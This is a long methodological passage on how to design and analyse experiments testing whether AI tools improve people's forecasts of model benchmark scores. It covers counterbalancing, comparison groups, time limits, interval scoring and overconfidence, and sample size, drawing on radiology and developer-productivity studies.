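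In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader judged half of the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves after a month. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers did the same with two sets of brain scans, swapping after an average of 45 days.

A gap between the phases gives participants time to forget the items, and counterbalancing keeps practice from favouring one condition, so neither replaces the other. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers judged all the images without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. They may have forgotten the images by then, but they were still more practised the second time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice in a counterbalanced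 order, without a formal gap. Memory was equally likely to affect either condition, but it could have made the two readings more alike and hidden a real difference.

A four-week gap works poorly for score forecasts. An X-ray stays the same, but new papers and models can appear within a month, and a developer may update the tool. A forecaster may also remember ten questions better than a radiologist remembers hundreds of images. It is simpler to give each person different questions in the two phases, hold the phases a few days apart and keep the same version of the tool throughout. With the four groups above, every question still gets forecasts both with and without the tool.

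The most thorough of these studies, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), used three arrangements to test how 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays under four conditions. One group saw each patient only once and went through the conditions in random order. A second group judged the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. A third group saw the AI system's predictions only after answering without them.

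Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of radiologists' diagnoses, but the radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software they worked in. So even if practice doesn't improve accuracy, it can make a tool seem to save time if people always use the tool second. Practice may affect the accuracy of novice forecasters more, because they have more to learn during a study than radiologists who were already experienced at reading X-rays.

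Using the same cases to measure both unaided skill and improvement can make weaker participants appear to benefit more than they do. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the radiologists from the same project. When they measured skill and improvement on the same cases, the apparent gain from AI rose by about 0.36 points for each extra point of unaided error. Most of this was probably regression to the mean, because someone who happens to do badly on a case without AI will tend to do better the next time, whatever help they get.

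When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements, the relation was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI didn't reliably predict who gained either. Novices therefore may not benefit more than experts from a forecasting tool. Researchers who want to divide forecasters by unaided accuracy should use some questions to measure that accuracy and others to measure the tool's benefit.

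### What the comparison group should have

In the earlier example with invented errors, people using the specialised tool had an MAE of 14. The comparison groups included people with no aid and people with general tools, and this table adds a group that gets the papers the tool found but not its analysis.

| What the comparison group has | MAE | Gain from the tool | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
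| The question only | 20 | 6 | Everything the tool provides |
| The papers the tool found, without its analysis | 17 | 3 | Its analysis and suggested forecast |
| Ordinary search and chatbots | 16 | 2 | Its advantage over software people already have |

The first two rows also show that the papers alone lowered the error by 3 points. If the papers account for nearly all of the gain, a good reading list might reduce error about as much as the tool.

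The FDA generally considers a clinician's usual reading without the device to be the most relevant comparison. For forecasters who already use chatbots, the equivalent is forecasting with ordinary search and chatbots, rather than with only the question. Researchers should name the chatbot, its version and whether it can search the web, because a result against an old chatbot may not hold against a new one.

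Mittal and colleagues combined two of these controls by giving people both chatbots and the tool's papers in the baseline phase. This was a demanding test of the tool's analysis, but it left out much of the benefit the tool might provide by finding papers a chatbot user would miss.

Agarwal and colleagues separated information from advice more completely. Their radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with AI predictions or with both. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A forecasting study could likewise give people the question alone, with papers, with the tool's forecast or with both. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether papers help people notice when the tool is wrong.

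Three conditions can be arranged in six orders, and more conditions in even more, so a small study may not have enough people to cover them all. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* describes a compromise. Four radiologists first classified reports unaided, then used two language models in a balanced order, six weeks apart. The balanced order makes the comparison between the two models fair, but practice could still affect the comparison with unaided work, which always came first.

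For some software, the FDA also suggests comparing a clinician who uses it with two clinicians who read the same scan. Forecasting studies could similarly compare the forecast of one person using the tool with the average forecast of two unaided people. If the average is as accurate, an organisation could ask a colleague instead of buying software.

### How much time people should have

A tool can change how long people work as well as how well they forecast. Suppose people without the tool stop after 5 minutes with an error of 18 points, but would reduce it to 15 points if they worked for 15 minutes. People with the tool work for 15 minutes and have an error of 14 points. The tool reduces error by 4 points if everyone chooses how long to work, but by only 1 point if everyone works for 15 minutes.

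Results with free time and with equal time are both correct. When people can work as they like, the result includes any extra effort the tool encourages. Giving them equal time shows whether the tool helps them use the same minutes better. Free time could have given the tool a considerable advantage among Mittal and colleagues' novices, who took about 14 minutes per question with it and 6 with chatbots.

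An equal time limit can also be unfair. Six minutes would have suited those novices when they used chatbots but cut most of them off when they used the specialised tool. Fourteen minutes would have left many of them with nothing to do in the baseline phase. A study could randomly assign each question a short or long limit and report the tool's gain under each.

Time spent waiting for the tool should count, because users would also wait in practice, but it is worth recording separately because a developer can make software faster without changing its forecasts. Time limits should apply to each question instead of the whole session, and people should enter a provisional forecast early. Otherwise, those who run out of time will leave questions unanswered, as two experts did in the assisted phase of that study. If the missing questions are the hard ones, the tool will look more accurate than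 it is.

### Blinding, training, payment and forbidden chatbots

Participants will usually know whether they have a tool, but they don't need to know which result the researchers hope for. The readers in the aneurysm study didn't know its design or the mix of cases. When a study compares two tools, researchers can hide which is which. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists used two versions of the same software without knowing which version they had. A forecasting study could put a specialised tool and a general chatbot behind the same interface, without product names, although the style of the answers might still reveal which is which. Whoever decides which forecasts to exclude should not know which condition each forecast came from.

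People need training before they use an unfamiliar tool, or the study will partly measure their confusion. The FDA recommends practice cases that aren't part of the test. The lung-screening study began with a presentation and a five-case trial run. Everyone should get this training before the first phase, including those who start without the tool.

The choice of examples affects how much people trust the tool. Before the aneurysm study, the researchers showed readers five cases the AI system got right, partly to build trust, and this may have led those readers to rely on it too much. A fairer introduction to a forecasting tool would use a random sample of its past forecasts with the true scores, including some large misses.

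Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check the tool's forecast instead of copying it. In a study by He and colleagues, the top 3% of trainees received 200 yuan, about $29. Prizes for only a few people can encourage them to gamble on extreme score forecasts, which are more likely than cautious ones to finish either first or last. Paying everyone a small amount for each forecast, based on its accuracy, avoids this. The rate should be the same with and without the tool, or people may try harder in one condition.

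Payment also makes it more tempting to use a forbidden chatbot. Suppose 30% of the people in the unaided condition secretly use one, and it lowers their error from 20 points to 16. The average error in that condition falls to 18.8, so a specialised tool with an error of 14 seems to reduce error by 4.8 points instead of 6.

The safest way to prevent participants from using other software is to supervise them on computers that don't have any. In remote studies, researchers can ask participants to agree to screen recording, and ask afterwards what they used, promising that an honest answer won't affect their pay. Researchers should also remove access to the tool between phases, so that participants who start with it can't use it in the phase without it.

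Removing everyone who admits to using a chatbot may create a new bias, because those people may differ from the rest in skill or effort. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the condition they were assigned to, and a second analysis should leave out forecasts made with forbidden help. If many people broke the rule, the study has compared the tool with a mixture of unaided work and general tools, and the researchers should describe the result that way.

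## What should forecasters be asked for, and how should answers be scored?

Forecasters should give a best guess and an 80% interval for every question. Researchers can then compare both with the true score to see how close the guesses were and whether forecasters knew how far off they might be. Participants' opinions of whether a tool helped are much weaker evidence, because people can be wrong even about whether it made them better or worse.

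### A best guess and an interval every time

People can understand "best guess" in different ways. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of scoring 0 on a coding test and a 40% chance of scoring 50. They might answer 20, which is the average, or 0, which would miss by less: 20 points on average, compared with 24 for an answer of 20. A study that uses the MAE should therefore tell participants to aim to miss by as few points as possible on average.

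Mittal and colleagues required a best guess but made the interval optional. Optional intervals can make comparisons between tools misleading, because people choose when to give them. Suppose people make 40 forecasts with chatbots and give intervals only for the 15 they feel sure about. If 12 of those intervals contain the true score, coverage is 80%, which looks perfect. If they had also given intervals for the other 25, perhaps only 12 of those would have contained the true score, making overall coverage 60%. Now suppose the specialised tool encourages people to give all 40 intervals, and 28 contain the true score. Measured coverage falls from 80% to 70%, even though coverage across all 40 forecasts has risen from 60% to 70%.

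The form should require both a best guess and an interval, and check that the guess lies inside the interval. Researchers should also save any interval the tool displays, because LITMUS (RE)AGENT can show one next to its final forecast and people may copy it. Coverage in the assisted phase would then partly measure the tool's calibration instead of the forecasters'.

### How the interval score works

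The interval score adds a penalty for missing the true score to the width of the interval. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u* and a true score *y*:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + 10 × (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval)

Lower is better, and there is no penalty if the interval contains *y*. Suppose the true score is 66.

| Interval | Width | Distance outside | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
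| 40 to 60 | 20 | 6 | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first interval is half as wide as the second but has twice the score, because it misses by 6 points. The third can't miss, but it does worst because it is so wide.

People get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has set the upper end at 60 but thinks there is a 25% chance that the true score is higher. Raising the upper end by a point adds 1 to the width but cuts the penalty by about 10 points in roughly a quarter of cases, or 2.5 on average. Raising it further keeps helping until the chance that the true score is higher falls to 10%, when the added width equals the average cut in the penalty. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side and 80% inside, as the question asked. For a 90% interval, the penalty would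 have to be 20 times the distance instead of 10.

Coverage alone doesn't encourage honesty in this way. Someone could answer "0 to 100" on four questions out of five and "0 to 0" on the fifth. If the fifth true score is 50, coverage is exactly 80%, although none of the five answers is useful. The average interval score is 180, worse than the 100 from answering "0 to 100" every time.

A narrow interval that just misses the true value can also be more useful than a wide one that contains it. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, give the example of two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, they expect many people to prefer the first estimate even though it is wrong. The first estimate also has the better (lower) interval score. In thousands of dollars,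 it scores 90, which is 40 for its width plus a penalty of 50 for missing by 5, while the second scores 600 for its width alone.

### Why people's intervals are usually too narrow

Researchers have found for decades that people's intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence implies. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. McKenzie and colleagues report that 90% intervals typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. They also describe a manufacturer that planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet the demand.

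In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% intervals that narrow would contain the true value 39% of the time, and would worsen the average interval score of a forecaster with an MAE of 15 from 66 to 92.

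Asking forecasters for each end of an interval separately can widen it. They first give a number they are 90% sure is below the true score, then one they are 90% sure is above it. A post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern describes a study in which 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a single range, and 57% when they gave the two ends separately. Even 57% is well short of 80%, and Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the benefit as slight. One explanation for the benefit, which they attribute to Soll and Klayman, is that two questions make people search their knowledge twice.

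*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step method. Experts gave realistic lowest and highest values and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the interval contained the true value. In three studies, 79 experts predicted rates of infectious diseases or numbers of marine animals. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. The method did better than one that fixed the confidence level in advance, but the plausible size of the advantage ranged from almost nothing to very large.

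The four-step method makes tools harder to compare because people choose their own confidence levels, so researchers have to convert the intervals to a common level. If someone gives a 20-point interval with 60% confidence, the converted 80% interval is 27 points wide when researchers scale it in proportion and 30 when they assume a bell curve. A study could avoid the conversion by asking people how confident they are as a fourth question, then letting them revise their intervals. Someone who is 60% confident that their interval contains the true score would widen it until they were 80% confident.

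People may be willing to do this. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes research in which people gave 90% intervals and then estimated that these would contain the true value much less than 90% of the time, for example 50%. They seem to have recognized that their intervals were too narrow only when someone asked. This revised version would need a small pilot because Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the original.

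Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed another method in 2010, in which the whole range of possible values is divided into bins and people state the probability that each bin contains the true value. Haran writes in a dissertation that this reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it. Bins can also show that a forecaster expects one of two very different scores. The forecaster who expected either 0 or 50 could put 60% in the lowest bin and 40% in a middle one, whereas an interval from 0 to 50 would not show that 25 is very unlikely. But ten bins require ten numbers per question, which is a lot of work for a participant with dozens of questions, so it makes more sense to use bins on a few questions where a model could either fail completely or do fairly well.

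Asking for intervals in the usual way and then stretching them all by a fixed factor may not reliably correct overconfidence, because overconfidence varies between groups. McKenzie and colleagues mention professional auditors whose 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, 81% of the 80% intervals for benchmark scores contained the true value, so stretching them by half would only have made them less informative. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently, but thinks that some psychological methods might help a lot.

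Whichever method a study uses, the question wording must be the same in every condition, because a change in wording could affect coverage more than a tool does.

### Experts can give better intervals without higher coverage

McKenzie and colleagues compared experts and novices by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology (IT) professionals about both the university and the IT industry. Each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Half of the 40 questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of students who were graduates, so they were similar to forecasting a model's score.

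On the percentage questions, experts' 90% intervals contained the true value 44% of the time, compared with 41% for novices, a difference that chance could explain. The experts' midpoints were closer to the true values, which should have raised their coverage, but their intervals were narrower, which should have lowered it. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

A study that reported only coverage would therefore have found almost no benefit from expertise, but the interval score can reveal one. Suppose the true score is 50, an expert answers 52 to 72, and a novice answers 53 to 83. Both miss, so coverage is zero for each, but the expert's interval score is 20 + 20 = 40 and the novice's is 30 + 30 = 60. A forecasting tool could similarly bring people closer to the true score and make them more confident without changing coverage.

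Other people also overestimate how well experts know their own limits. In a second experiment, 136 students predicted that experts' 90% intervals would contain the true value about 75% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was much closer to the truth. A manager who receives an expert's interval may therefore trust it too much, whether or not the expert used a tool.

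### Scores near 0 or 100

Scores on coding tests in less common languages can be close to 0, and scores on easy tests can be close to 100, so good intervals for these tests are often lopsided. Someone whose best guess is 2 might reasonably give an interval from 0 to 12, but a form that asked for "plus or minus" a number of points wouldn't allow it. Researchers shouldn't substitute the middle of an interval for the best guess, since the middle of this one is 6. McKenzie and colleagues used midpoints, which usually work well, but warn that they may not work well near a natural boundary.

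The interval score needs no adjustment for intervals that start at 0. If the true score is 1.5, the interval from 0 to 12 gets an interval score of 12. Coverage is harder to interpret for these intervals. No true score can fall below 0, so a well-calibrated interval that starts there has only a 10% chance of missing, all at the upper end, and should contain the true score about 90% of the time. If many questions are like this, coverage of 85% or 90% doesn't mean that forecasters were too cautious.

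Researchers can deal with this by reporting coverage separately for intervals that touch 0 or 100. They shouldn't group questions by true score instead, because the questions on which models scored very low will include many on which people had good reason to expect higher scores, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem to do badly on them. Researchers should also decide in advance to count a true score exactly at the end of an interval as inside it, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

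When scores are near 0, an error of a few points can be large in proportion. If the true score is 1.5, a forecast of 5 is more than three times the true score but only 3.5 points off. Someone choosing a model for real work would probably reject a model with either score, so points are the better measure for most purposes. The ratio of forecast to true score is also undefined when the true score is 0.

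### Why feeling more certain is not calibration

After using LITMUS (RE)AGENT, participants more often said that they would be very surprised if their forecast were wrong by 5 points. This greater confidence is an improvement only if misses that large became rarer. Even with the true scores, it would be hard to check calibration from these answers, because one person might be "very surprised" by something with a 30% chance and another only by something with a 5% chance. A better question is, "What is the chance that your forecast is within 5 points of the true score?" If forecasters are well calibrated, about 70% of the forecasts they give a 70% chance will be that close.

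Forecasters should also be more confident in their good forecasts than in their bad ones. Someone who always reports a 30% chance of being within 5 points, and is within 5 points 30% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which forecasts to trust.

Experts' confidence can be almost useless for this purpose. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) gave 48 journal editors and editorial board members short descriptions of management research. The experts judged which of four journal tiers had published each piece and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

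| | Experts | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 174 |
| Judgments | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.056 | 0.095 |

Chance could explain the experts' correlation of 0.056. The juniors' 0.095 is statistically significant because there were so many judgments, but it is too small to be much practical use. The experts' self-rated familiarity with a topic was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.013. These correlations may understate the link somewhat, since a bold person's 3 may mean the same as a cautious person's 2. Also, the task was to identify a journal's tier, not to predict a measured result.

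If an AI forecasting tool displays a confidence level, researchers should also check how well it matches the tool's accuracy before they encourage people to rely on it. Gong and colleagues trained language models on past publication records. Across eight fields, these models were right 94.6% of the time on the 10% of judgments in which they were most confident. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, was right about a third of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 63 percentage points on average.

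### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge whether a tool has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for.

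| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time for a task that takes an hour without it to 48 minutes, but the measured result implies about 71 minutes. The plausible range for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts the developers' belief that AI had made them faster.

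The measured times came mostly from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task, and these records contradicted their overall judgment. They could note the time they had spent, but could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Similarly, participants in a forecasting study who say whether a tool improved their forecasts cannot observe what they would have forecast without it. Their reports of how many papers they opened, or of a tool that crashed, are probably much more reliable.

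AI tools may no longer slow developers down. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

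METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take them 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. A study of forecasting tools can avoid part of this problem by assigning the questions itself, so that participants can't hold back the ones where they expect the tool to help most. It should still record who declines to take part or drops out.

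Other recent evidence also suggests larger gains, though none of it comes from experiments. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. The median answers to three versions of a question about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

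Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce, if each line of code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

The first trial compared people's beliefs with a measured result more directly than any of this later evidence does. METR knows of no other study of AI and productivity that both surveyed and tested the same people on the same measure. A forecasting study could easily do this by asking participants at the end how many points they think the tool took off their average error, then comparing their answers with the actual change.

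### Which results should count most

The main outcome should be the MAE of people's best guesses across all the questions they were assigned. It shows whether a tool makes forecasts more accurate, and it is measured in points, which anyone can understand. Researchers should name it before the study begins, because if they test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has about a 40% chance of appearing to make a difference on at least one.

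The most important secondary outcome is the average interval score, because best guesses can improve while intervals get worse. The results below are invented, with errors assumed to follow a bell curve.

| | General tools | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 16 | 14 |
| Average width of 80% intervals | 51 | 24 |
| Coverage | 80% | 51% |
| Average interval score | 70 | 76 |

The specialised tool brings people's best guesses 2 points closer to the true scores, but it also leads them to halve the width of their intervals, far more than the gain in accuracy justifies. An organisation that uses only the best guesses should prefer the specialised tool. One that also needs to know how wrong a forecast could be might be better off with general tools, or with the specialised tool's best guesses and wider intervals around them. Reporting width and coverage alongside the interval score lets readers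 see the reason for the difference.

Two other secondary outcomes are useful for tools that occasionally miss by a lot. One is the share of forecasts off by more than 30 points, which would show whether people catch the tool's worst mistakes. The other is how often forecasts fall within 5 points of the true score, compared with the probability people gave for being that close. Studies should also report time per question, since a small gain in accuracy may not be worth much extra work. Ratings of trust, usefulness and justification can help a developer improve the tool, but they shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy.

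If participants earn money for accuracy, part of the payment should depend on the interval score, or they will have little reason to think about their intervals. Researchers should explain the rule with a worked example before the first question. Penalties can be large (an interval from 0 to 0 scores 1,000 if the true score is 100), so researchers may want to set a minimum payment. They should add up the scores over the whole study and apply the minimum only to the total payment. If each question has its own minimum, a larger miss doesn't reduce the payment further once the minimum is reached, and people may gamble on intervals that are too narrow. Applying the minimum to the total makes this much less likely.

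## How many people and questions does a comparison need?

A comparison of forecasting tools needs many questions as well as many people. In a study designed like Mittal and colleagues', with eight people and five different questions in each phase, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a tool's benefit only if it cut the average error by about 23 points. With 40 people and 40 counterbalanced questions, they could detect a reduction of about 4 points. Testing whether novices benefit more than experts would require even more people.

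### Why more people can't make up for too few questions

The participants in a study are a sample of the people who might use a tool, and researchers want to know whether it would help others too. The questions are also a sample, because people would use the tool on questions that were not in the study.

*Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells an example from Clark (1973). Two researchers tested the same hypothesis about language, each with a different set of 20 words. Their results were both statistically significant but contradicted each other. Each researcher had treated their 20 words as if they were all the words that mattered, a mistake Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect" fallacy.

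The same thing can happen with forecasts. If eight people use a tool that doesn't help on five questions that happen to be easier than the five they answered without it, nearly everyone improves. An ordinary paired test accounts only for differences between people, so this improvement would look like strong evidence for the tool. With the amounts of variation in the example below, the test would give a significant result for a useless tool 46% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 people and still only five questions per phase, it would do so 84% of the time, because a larger group gives a more precise measure of the difference between the two sets of questions, which is unrelated to the tool.

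These rates are high but not unheard of. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that treat only the people or only the items as a sample. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that a study with too few items can miss a real effect even if it is analysed correctly. Many researchers assume that adding people will bring the chance of detecting the effect close to 100%, but if the number of items stays fixed, that chance often levels off well below 100%. They cite a review of research on detecting lies, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge. Their earlier paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), warned that psychologists seldom allow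 for the sampling of items.

### A model of forecasting error

Judd and colleagues describe each response as a sum of separate influences. In its simplest form, their model for the absolute error of a score forecast is:

absolute error = overall average + condition + person + question + remainder

Suppose the overall average error is 16 points. The tool lowers errors by 2 points, this person's errors are usually 3 points larger than average, and this question adds 10 because its true score is surprising. The remainder is whatever affects only this person's answer to this question, such as a lucky guess that takes off 5 points. The error is then 16 − 2 + 3 + 10 − 5 = 22 points.

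How precisely a study can measure the tool's effect depends on how much each part varies. This example assumes a standard deviation of 12 points between questions and 12 for the remainder. Nobody has published these figures for people's score forecasts, but 12 is plausible for both. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve and average 16 points in size, their sizes have a standard deviation of about 12. Someone who answered 50 to each of the eight questions in the human study that have published scores would have errors with a standard deviation of 13.

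Eight people answer five questions in each condition, so there are 40 answers with the tool and 40 without. The person part cancels because the same people work in both conditions. If the questions differ between the phases, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the measured gain has two parts:

- from the questions: 2 × 12² / 5 = 57.6
- from the remainder: 2 × 12² / 40 = 7.2

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one. It is the square root of the total, √64.8, or about 8 points. Counterbalancing removes the part of the total that comes from the questions, so the standard error falls to √7.2, or about 2.7 points.

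Power is the probability that a study will give a statistically significant result if the true effect is a given size. Power reaches 80%, a common target, when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*).

| Arrangement | Standard error of the gain | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions in each phase | 8.0 | 23 |
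| Counterbalanced questions | 2.7 | 7.5 |

A gain of 23 points is larger than the entire average error of the unaided researchers in the pilot by Park and colleagues, which was 19.6 points. So even if Mittal and colleagues published their participants' errors, readers probably could not tell from them whether the tool had helped. The figure of 23 is also slightly too low, because ten questions provide very little data for estimating the variation between questions. A test that allows for this would need a gain of about 26 points.

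With ten questions, increasing the number of people from eight to 1,000 would lower the smallest detectable gain only from 23 points to 21. Keeping eight people and increasing the number of questions to 40 would lower it to 11.

### When a tool helps on some questions and not on others

So far the example assumes that the tool helps everyone equally on every question. In practice, some people will use it better than others, and it will have good evidence for some questions and none for others. The full model includes both kinds of variation, which counterbalancing doesn't remove. For a counterbalanced study in which everyone answers every question:

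(standard error)² = *a*² / people + *b*² / questions + 4 × *r*² / (people × questions)

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the gain between people, *b* is its standard deviation between questions, and *r* is the standard deviation of the remainder. "Questions" means the total number of questions, and each person answers half of them with the tool. If *a* and *b* are both 5 points, the detectable gain in the example rises from 7.5 points to 10.

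The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues suggests how large *b* can be. On that study's scale, the gain from the careful assistant averaged 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between questions. At the same ratio, a gain of about 5 points would have a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points.

This variation makes that experiment's result much less certain than you would expect with 991 participants. If we treat the six questions as a sample, the careful assistant plausibly reduced error by anywhere from about 2% to 45%. For the noisy assistant, the range includes zero. The experiment still shows that the assistants helped on those six questions taken together, but it is weaker evidence about other questions.

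Researchers can use the same check on their own results by calculating the average gain on each question, then testing whether those averages differ from zero. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people and between questions at the same time, makes better use of the data and can handle more complicated designs. Ordinary power calculators don't work for such studies, as *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains, because they assume that the choice of questions adds no variation. Judd and colleagues offer an online calculator that accounts for this variation.

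A study that repeats another to check its result needs new questions as well as new people, and often more questions than the original, according to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*. If new forecasters answered the same ten questions about code generation, they could easily reproduce a gain that existed only on those ten.

### Four novices and four experts

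Comparing novices with experts is harder than measuring the tool's overall effect. Suppose researchers had each person's gain in accuracy from the study by Mittal and colleagues. A permutation test would calculate how often randomly dividing the eight people into two groups of four produces a difference at least as large as the real one. There are only 70 such divisions. Even if every novice gained more than every expert, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped would both count, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

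The next smallest possible p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual 5% limit. So if even one expert gained more than one of the novices, the difference between the groups could not be significant. With three people in each group, no result could be significant.

Each group also has only four people. If one expert misunderstood the tool and gained 20 points less as a result, the experts' average gain would fall by 5 points. With 40 experts, it would fall by half a point.

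Both groups answered the same questions, so easier questions in one phase would raise both groups' gains by about the same amount, and this effect would mostly cancel when the groups are compared. But each group has only half the people, and the difference between the groups includes the errors in both averages. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall gain in the counterbalanced example, and the detectable difference is 15 points instead of 7.5. Detecting a difference of 7.5 points would require four times as many people.

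Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by testing each group separately, but that doesn't test whether the groups' gains differ. Suppose novices gain 6 points and experts gain 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The difference between the gains is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so novices could plausibly have gained anywhere from 5 points less than experts to 9 points more. These results don't show that the tool helps only novices, even though only the novices' gain is statistically significant.

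Mittal and colleagues write that novices benefited more overall, but they report no standard errors or test of the difference. Confidence rose by 0.3 more for novices than for experts, while justification rose slightly more for experts. If the experts gave 15 answers with the tool, confidence ratings one step higher on about five of them would have closed the 0.3 gap.

The claim also depends on how researchers measure a gain. If novices' error falls from 24 points to 18 and experts' from 12 to 9, novices improve by twice as many points, but both groups cut their error by a quarter. Researchers should decide before the study which measure matters. For someone who needs accurate forecasts, it is usually the change in points.

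### What "expert" stands for in a small group

Even a clear difference between four novices and four experts wouldn't show that expertise caused it. The experts in the study were also more senior than the novices, and probably older and busier. The experts varied in how well they knew code generation, and undergraduates and professors may have different reasons for accepting a developer's invitation. Eight people are too few to separate these influences.

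A larger sample alone doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts. But they can record each person's seniority, knowledge of the exact task and forecasting experience, and recruit people with different combinations of these, such as senior researchers from other fields and students who have published on multilingual models. With enough people, they can estimate how each characteristic relates to the gain.

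A better solution is to ask each person some questions on which they are an expert and others on which they are a novice, as McKenzie and colleagues did with students and IT professionals. A study of forecasting tools could recruit specialists in machine translation and specialists in code generation, and ask both groups about both tasks. Each person's seniority and motivation would then be the same on both tasks. This wouldn't show how the tool helps complete beginners, but it would much better isolate the effect of subject knowledge.

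Missing answers make the groups even harder to compare. Suppose experts have an average error of 16 points without a tool. With the tool, they give only 15 of their 20 answers, and those have an average error of 12 points, so the tool seems to lower their error by 4 points. If the five missing answers would have had an average error of 28 points, the average across all 20 would be 16, the same as without the tool.

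People who run out of time may well skip the questions they find hardest. Statistical models can handle missing answers, but Judd and colleagues point out that the results are unbiased only if the answers are missing at random, which they call "a highly dubious assumption". Researchers can check how much the missing answers matter by filling them in twice, once with the person's smallest error in that phase and once with the largest. If the conclusion changes, they don't have enough answers to support it.

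### Five intervals say little about calibration

Small samples are also poor for judging whether people know how wrong they might be. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives five 80% intervals and the results are independent, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five contain the true score and a 26% chance that three or fewer do. A perfectly calibrated person with five questions could therefore easily have coverage of 100% or 60%.

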